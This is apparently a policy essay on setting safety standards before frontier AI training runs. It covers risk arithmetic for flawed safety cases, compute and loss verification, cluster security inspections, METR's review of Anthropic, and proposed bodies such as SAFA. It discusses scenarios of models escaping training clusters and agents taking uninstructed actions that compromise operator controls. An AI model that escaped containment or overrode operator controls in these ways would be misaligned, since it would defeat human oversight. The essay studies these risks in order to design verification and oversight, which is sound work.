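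The chance that the expert's argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. In a sample from two prominent journals, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly small ones. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and their figure for it is only an illustration. The formula therefore doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, only that 10⁻⁴⁰ could not be the answer to the public's question.

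Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. With a moderate calculated risk, they agree that the true risk could just as well be lower.

They suggest examining an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Boeing's analysis of the 787's battery failed because its model misjudged how a fault would spread.

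Applied to a training run, the formula can give a much higher risk than the safety case claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety case puts the chance of a model escaping at one in a million. Reviewers are 90 per cent confident in its theory of what the model can do, 95 per cent confident in its description of the cluster, and 99 per cent confident in its arithmetic. The probability that the argument is sound is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85 per cent. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping when the argument is flawed, the total chance of escape is about 1.5 per cent, which is 15,000 times the claimed figure. Improving the claimed figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the total.

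A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would help much more. If it had the same 15 per cent chance of a flaw, both arguments would fail about 2.4 per cent of the time, and the chance of escape would drop to roughly 0.24 per cent. The dead stars provided such an argument for the collider. For a cluster, one argument might be that the barriers will hold, and another that nothing valuable or connected is within reach if they break. A standard could require two such arguments before a run, and reviewers could check them for shared assumptions.

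Cosmic rays had already produced collisions like the collider's many times, and at higher energies. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because a frontier run by definition goes beyond every earlier run.

### What frontier AI lacks and what it could copy

The other industries use physical theory to set their pass criteria. Vogtle's designers, for example, used it to calculate the pressure the nuclear plant had to withstand. The closest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, which forecasts a model's loss, but nobody can work out from that forecast how strong a sandbox the model will need.

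The other industries also count their failures. Reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores at three power plants have melted in major accidents, about one per 4,000 reactor-years. A 1975 US government study estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years for American reactors of the time. The comparison is crude because the designs differ, but it shows that the estimate may have been too low. Boeing's critics could make a similar comparison after 100,000 flight hours.

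AI companies have only begun to agree on what to count. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents that three US agencies published on 16 October. The practices define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If companies reported both in those terms, a standards body could eventually estimate how often a type of barrier fails. Until they do, a count of 80 incidents at one company can't be compared with a count at another.

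Old failure data are useful only if the design stays similar. Vogtle's fourth reactor has the same design as its third and entered service nine months later, so the builders could apply what they had learned. A valve maker sells the same valve for years, so its failure data stay relevant, but frontier developers change the architecture, data and training method within months, and each change makes the earlier record less relevant. Another reason to expect better evidence about the clusters and off switches is that they change more slowly than the models.

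Agreeing on acceptance criteria before the result is known requires none of these things. The containment's leak limit was useful because neither the owners nor the NRC could adjust it after seeing the reading. Anthropic's reviewers of Mythos 5.2 had no such figure for novel weapons. A figure set a year earlier might have been a poor choice, but outsiders could have argued about it before there was a product to sell.

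Under the October practices, organisations should assess risks before a training run and start only when their leadership is satisfied. The decision comes at the right time, but the people who want to proceed decide what counts as acceptable risk, as with Anthropic's six-week delay. A nuclear licence would set a measurable limit, and the owners would need the regulator's consent to change it.

Fixed criteria can slow a project down. Vogtle's third reactor started about seven years late, and together with the fourth it cost more than $30 billion. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of the designer, Westinghouse, caused most of the trouble, but every departure from the licensed design that affected a criterion also meant paperwork and waiting. An AI developer that needed a regulator's consent for each change to a training method would work far more slowly. A standards body could limit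 the delay by specifying the required result, such as all output stopping within 60 seconds, and letting the developer decide how to achieve it.

Before a plant with a combined licence loads fuel, opponents can ask the NRC for a hearing, but they have to show that the plant has not met, or will not meet, a particular criterion in its licence. They can't challenge the criteria themselves. This protects the owners from officials who change their minds after construction. The rule is fair for reactors because engineers have had decades to learn what the criteria should cover. Applied to a training run, it would also block an objection from someone who noticed, a week before the start, that the criteria had missed a hazard.

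## Whether outsiders can check compliance, and whether a standard would bind

Because a reactor's licence is public and government inspectors have been inside the plant, opponents can argue that the reactor fails a criterion in the licence. A training run takes place in a private data centre, and usually only the developer's employees know whether it meets a requirement.

A criterion can therefore be easy for a developer to test but useless to outsiders. OpenAI can measure the log-perplexity of its base models very precisely, but nobody outside the company can confirm the result. A before-training check also needs someone other than the developer to confirm the result before the run starts, but some of the best verification methods produce evidence only during the run or after it.

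### Planned and actual compute

Planned compute is the easiest thing for outsiders to confirm, because chips and electricity leave records with other companies. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, the cloud provider knows how many it has reserved for the developer, and the power company knows how much electricity the site can draw. (Google is an awkward case, since it designs its own chips and owns many of its data centres.)

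An inspector can use a site's power supply to work out a ceiling on how much computation it can do in a given time. Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site needs about 40 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can't reach the threshold during a shorter reservation. But the developer may have other sites, and the records don't show what the chips will be doing, which for many of them may be serving customers.

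In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are used. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector would read the fingerprints on some of the chips, ask for the record of the run that produced them, and rerun short stretches of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train on a hidden stock.

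Inspectors can keep the work manageable by sampling chips at random. If one chip in 100 has worked on an undeclared run, an inspector who reads 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did, even in a very large cluster. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way because much of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, and a chip used for that looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

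Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify compliance by combining these approaches, but some of the technology still has to be built or stress-tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A standard would have to state which level it requires, because "an auditor confirmed the compute" could describe the lowest level or the highest.

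Much of this research is about treaties, where a government may hide whole facilities from inspectors. Domestic inspectors have an easier job because courts can punish a company that lies to inspectors, and the company's employees can report the lie.

Before a run, an inspector can confirm the compute ceiling and the list of chips, and check that the logging works. Nobody can confirm how much compute the developer uses until the developer has used it, so this part of the standard has to require measuring compute during the run and stopping the run if it reaches the ceiling.

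### Security that inspectors have to see for themselves

Outsiders have to go in and attack the cluster to learn whether a model could escape from it, because records from chip makers and power companies don't show this. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system in October, which shows that invited outsiders can do this usefully.

The inspectors' result applies to the cluster as it was on the day of the inspection. An engineer may change a network setting the following week, and the approval would then no longer match the cluster. The inspectors could record a fingerprint of every approved setting, and the developer could make the training software refuse to start if the current settings don't match. This would catch later changes but not mistakes the inspectors had overlooked. The inspectors would also leave with detailed knowledge of the cluster's weak points, so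 they would need protection against theft as well.

### Why nobody can confirm OpenAI's loss figures

An outsider would need the base models, the test set and the measuring software to reproduce the scores in Pachocki's essay. OpenAI has published none of them, and customers can't measure the base models because they can query only models that have been through later training. Microsoft used the test set only to score its own model, so its result doesn't confirm OpenAI's figure of 0.76. Nothing suggests that OpenAI invented the numbers, but a legal limit can't rely on scores that outsiders are unable to check.

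An outside tester could measure the model's loss without the developer handing over the weights, and while keeping the test text private so that nobody trains on it. They could use a machine in the developer's building that both have inspected and that is disconnected from any network. The developer would load the model, and the tester would load the text. They would take only the score out of the room, then wipe the machine.

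The test wouldn't need much text. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent tokens needed for a margin of error m, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = (1.96σ/m)²

With a σ of 1.5 and a margin of 0.005, the tester would need about 350,000 tokens. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the tester would want several times as many, but a large cluster could process them very quickly. If the tester used only text written after the developer finished collecting data, the model couldn't have memorised it. But the next round would need newer text, and the tester would have to show that it was no easier or harder to predict than the earlier text.

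A limit on log-perplexity gives a developer a reason to submit a weaker checkpoint for testing than the one it is training. The tester could guard against this by comparing the submitted weights with the fingerprints on the cluster's chips, so Shavit's scheme would help verify limits on loss as well as compute.

Before pretraining, the tester can check only a forecast, by repeating some of the small trial runs behind it. For a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a trial at one ten-thousandth of the compute takes about seven hours on 1,000 chips. It is harder for the tester to find out about trials that the developer left out because they didn't fit the curve.

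### Embedded evaluators

A visitor typically has to ask for the logs, draft plans and discarded trials that an employee can look up. In September Amodei promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then promised to match it.

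An embedded evaluator could be very useful before a run, because they can read the plan as the team writes it, see whether anyone answered internal dissent, and notice when the team moves a deadline. Amodei promised access, but an evaluator who finds a serious problem the night before a run also needs the power to delay the run, or at least a regulator to report the problem to.

Evaluators who stay a long time may also become reluctant to embarrass the people they assess, because they eat lunch with them and depend on the company for access. A standard could set fixed terms, let someone other than the company choose the evaluators, and forbid the company from dismissing them because of a finding.

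### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's autumn review of Anthropic gives a good idea of what outsiders can learn with this much access. The review is separate from the embedded evaluators and began before that commitment, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and analysed internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to a summary quoted by thezvi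 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data also included forecasts of a future model's results. An outsider who reads such forecasts before each run could compare them with the outcome and measure the typical error. A pass mark depends on that error, and a developer might prefer to understate it.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration came from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Even this much access therefore didn't settle the figure.

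The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. This is awkward for any standard that relies on chip records, because an inspector who looked only at compute would have missed the doubling.

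The review also corrected the company's public account. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

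Outsiders can't check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is fair, and it would apply to almost any evidence about how a company trains its next model. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

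A criterion fixed in advance would reduce the problem. METR's investigation was open-ended, so its argument was much weaker once the evidence was removed. If a standard allowed at most five escapes in 1,000 attempts, the examiner could publish "passed" or "failed" without revealing anything about the cluster, and readers would know what the result meant. The examiner could give the full evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the unredacted report.

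METR was studying models that already existed, and nobody had asked it to decide whether a run could begin. An examiner with that job couldn't take 11 weeks each time, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

### Who would write and enforce the standard

The most concrete industry plan is the standards body that OpenAI confirmed it was working on with Anthropic and Google. The companies provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal oversight.

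The longest public account of what SAFA would do comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, as 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They said SAFA would support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and settle how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had the resources to do the testing.

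Most of that work starts once a model exists. The exception is the work on existing promises, because these now include OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs and Amodei's call for an assessment before training. SAFA could turn them into criteria that apply before training, but none of the reports says it will.

FINRA, the model for SAFA, has power over brokers because American law requires nearly all of them to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. A SAFA without government oversight could expel a member, which might embarrass the company but wouldn't stop its next training run. The choice of scientific advisers could also create a conflict of interest. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was among those under discussion, and if she helped set the rules for accrediting evaluators, her own organisation would be among the applicants. 李 notes that the group had not formally approached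 everyone on the list.

Government bodies are more independent but don't have much more power over training. The American and British institutes first tested a model jointly in 2024, before the release of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements that covered testing before and after release. Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary and concerns release.

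California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, is binding and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi (2026), describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If a company commits in its framework to passing 59 stop drills before every RL run, the state can hold it to that. But the company decides whether to include such a rule, and can later remove it as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

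California's legislature also passed a bill that would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors, and another that would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed both in September, in a post by Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Trained and registered auditors would help anyone who wanted a check before training, but registration and audits don't determine whether a run may start.

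On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| | Does it reach the time before training? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA (planned) | Only if it turns members' promises about training into criteria | Members only, with no announced penalty |
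| American and British institutes | No, their tests need a model | No, developers take part by agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Only through rules that a company puts in its own framework | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's auditor bills | No, they concern the auditors | Only auditors and assessment organisations |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Only as evidence about how a company behaved before earlier runs | Yes |
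| White House Accord | Internal controls could cover it, but nothing ties them to the start of a run | No |

The European Union's duties start earlier than most of these, but they don't make a developer wait for permission either.

### Promises under competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the thresholds for its next safety level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give warning of it, before it trained any model at the level below, ASL-3. Anyone could have checked this rule by seeing whether the document existed. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's policy by then contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Outsiders could confirm that Anthropic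 had not met the rule, but this made no difference because the company had written the rule and could change it.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Tom's Hardware reported, it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who was ahead. The six-week delay in November went further than this because Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals, though it was a short delay rather than an open-ended pause.

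The word "verifiably" matters a great deal if Anthropic means what it said. If each company would slow down if the others did, and continues only because it can't be sure they would, then good verification might be enough without penalties. OpenAI has complained that it can't see what standards its rivals apply. A shared reviewer could help with that without passing on any secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given the same reviewer access to their most capable internal models, for the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

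If a company would rather keep going while the others stop, verification has to come with a penalty. A purely commercial developer will obey a rule only if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that an inspector catches a violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If starting a run early is worth $500 million and the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. That is a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. Blocking the release of a model trained in breach of the rules would hurt more than a fine, though it wouldn't undo any damage during the run.

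Some developers haven't agreed to slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, according to 李, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected in public. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Rivals that agree on when to start their training runs may also break competition law, which is another reason to want a statute.

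An American statute wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, according to WPXI. If every new model started six weeks late and Chinese developers kept their present pace, four delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Amodei could still be right that the delay is worth it, but a standard that adds months to every run would need an agreement with China, though not necessarily a treaty as strict as MIRI's. OpenAI wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop, Lehane writes, but it doesn't say how anyone would inspect a foreign data centre.

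### Whether shared rules would protect the largest firms

Three of the leading companies are designing SAFA, and some people in the industry fear that it will keep competitors out. 李 reports that the worry is greatest for developers of open models, who might have little say in the standards. Meta and many of these developers would not face the first round of assessments, but SAFA's rules could apply to them once their models were capable enough. Lehane's partial answer is that frontier rules should cover only the "handful" of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems.

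The cost of the examination itself is probably a minor barrier. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year of METR's staff time, plus a good deal of Anthropic's. Monitoring that uses 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored is expensive, but the cost grows with the size of the run, so a small developer pays less. An isolated cluster and a security team that can respond at night cost a lot even for the first run, which favours companies that already have them.

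A limit on capability, by contrast, would put the leading company at a disadvantage. If developers had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, the leader would have to stop first, and the others could catch up. Leading companies therefore have more to gain from onerous procedures than from a strict limit on the models, and outsiders reading SAFA's first draft should look at how much of it consists of procedures and how much of limits. Giving smaller developers seats on the committee that writes the criteria would help with the procedures, since they would notice which ones only a very large company could afford.
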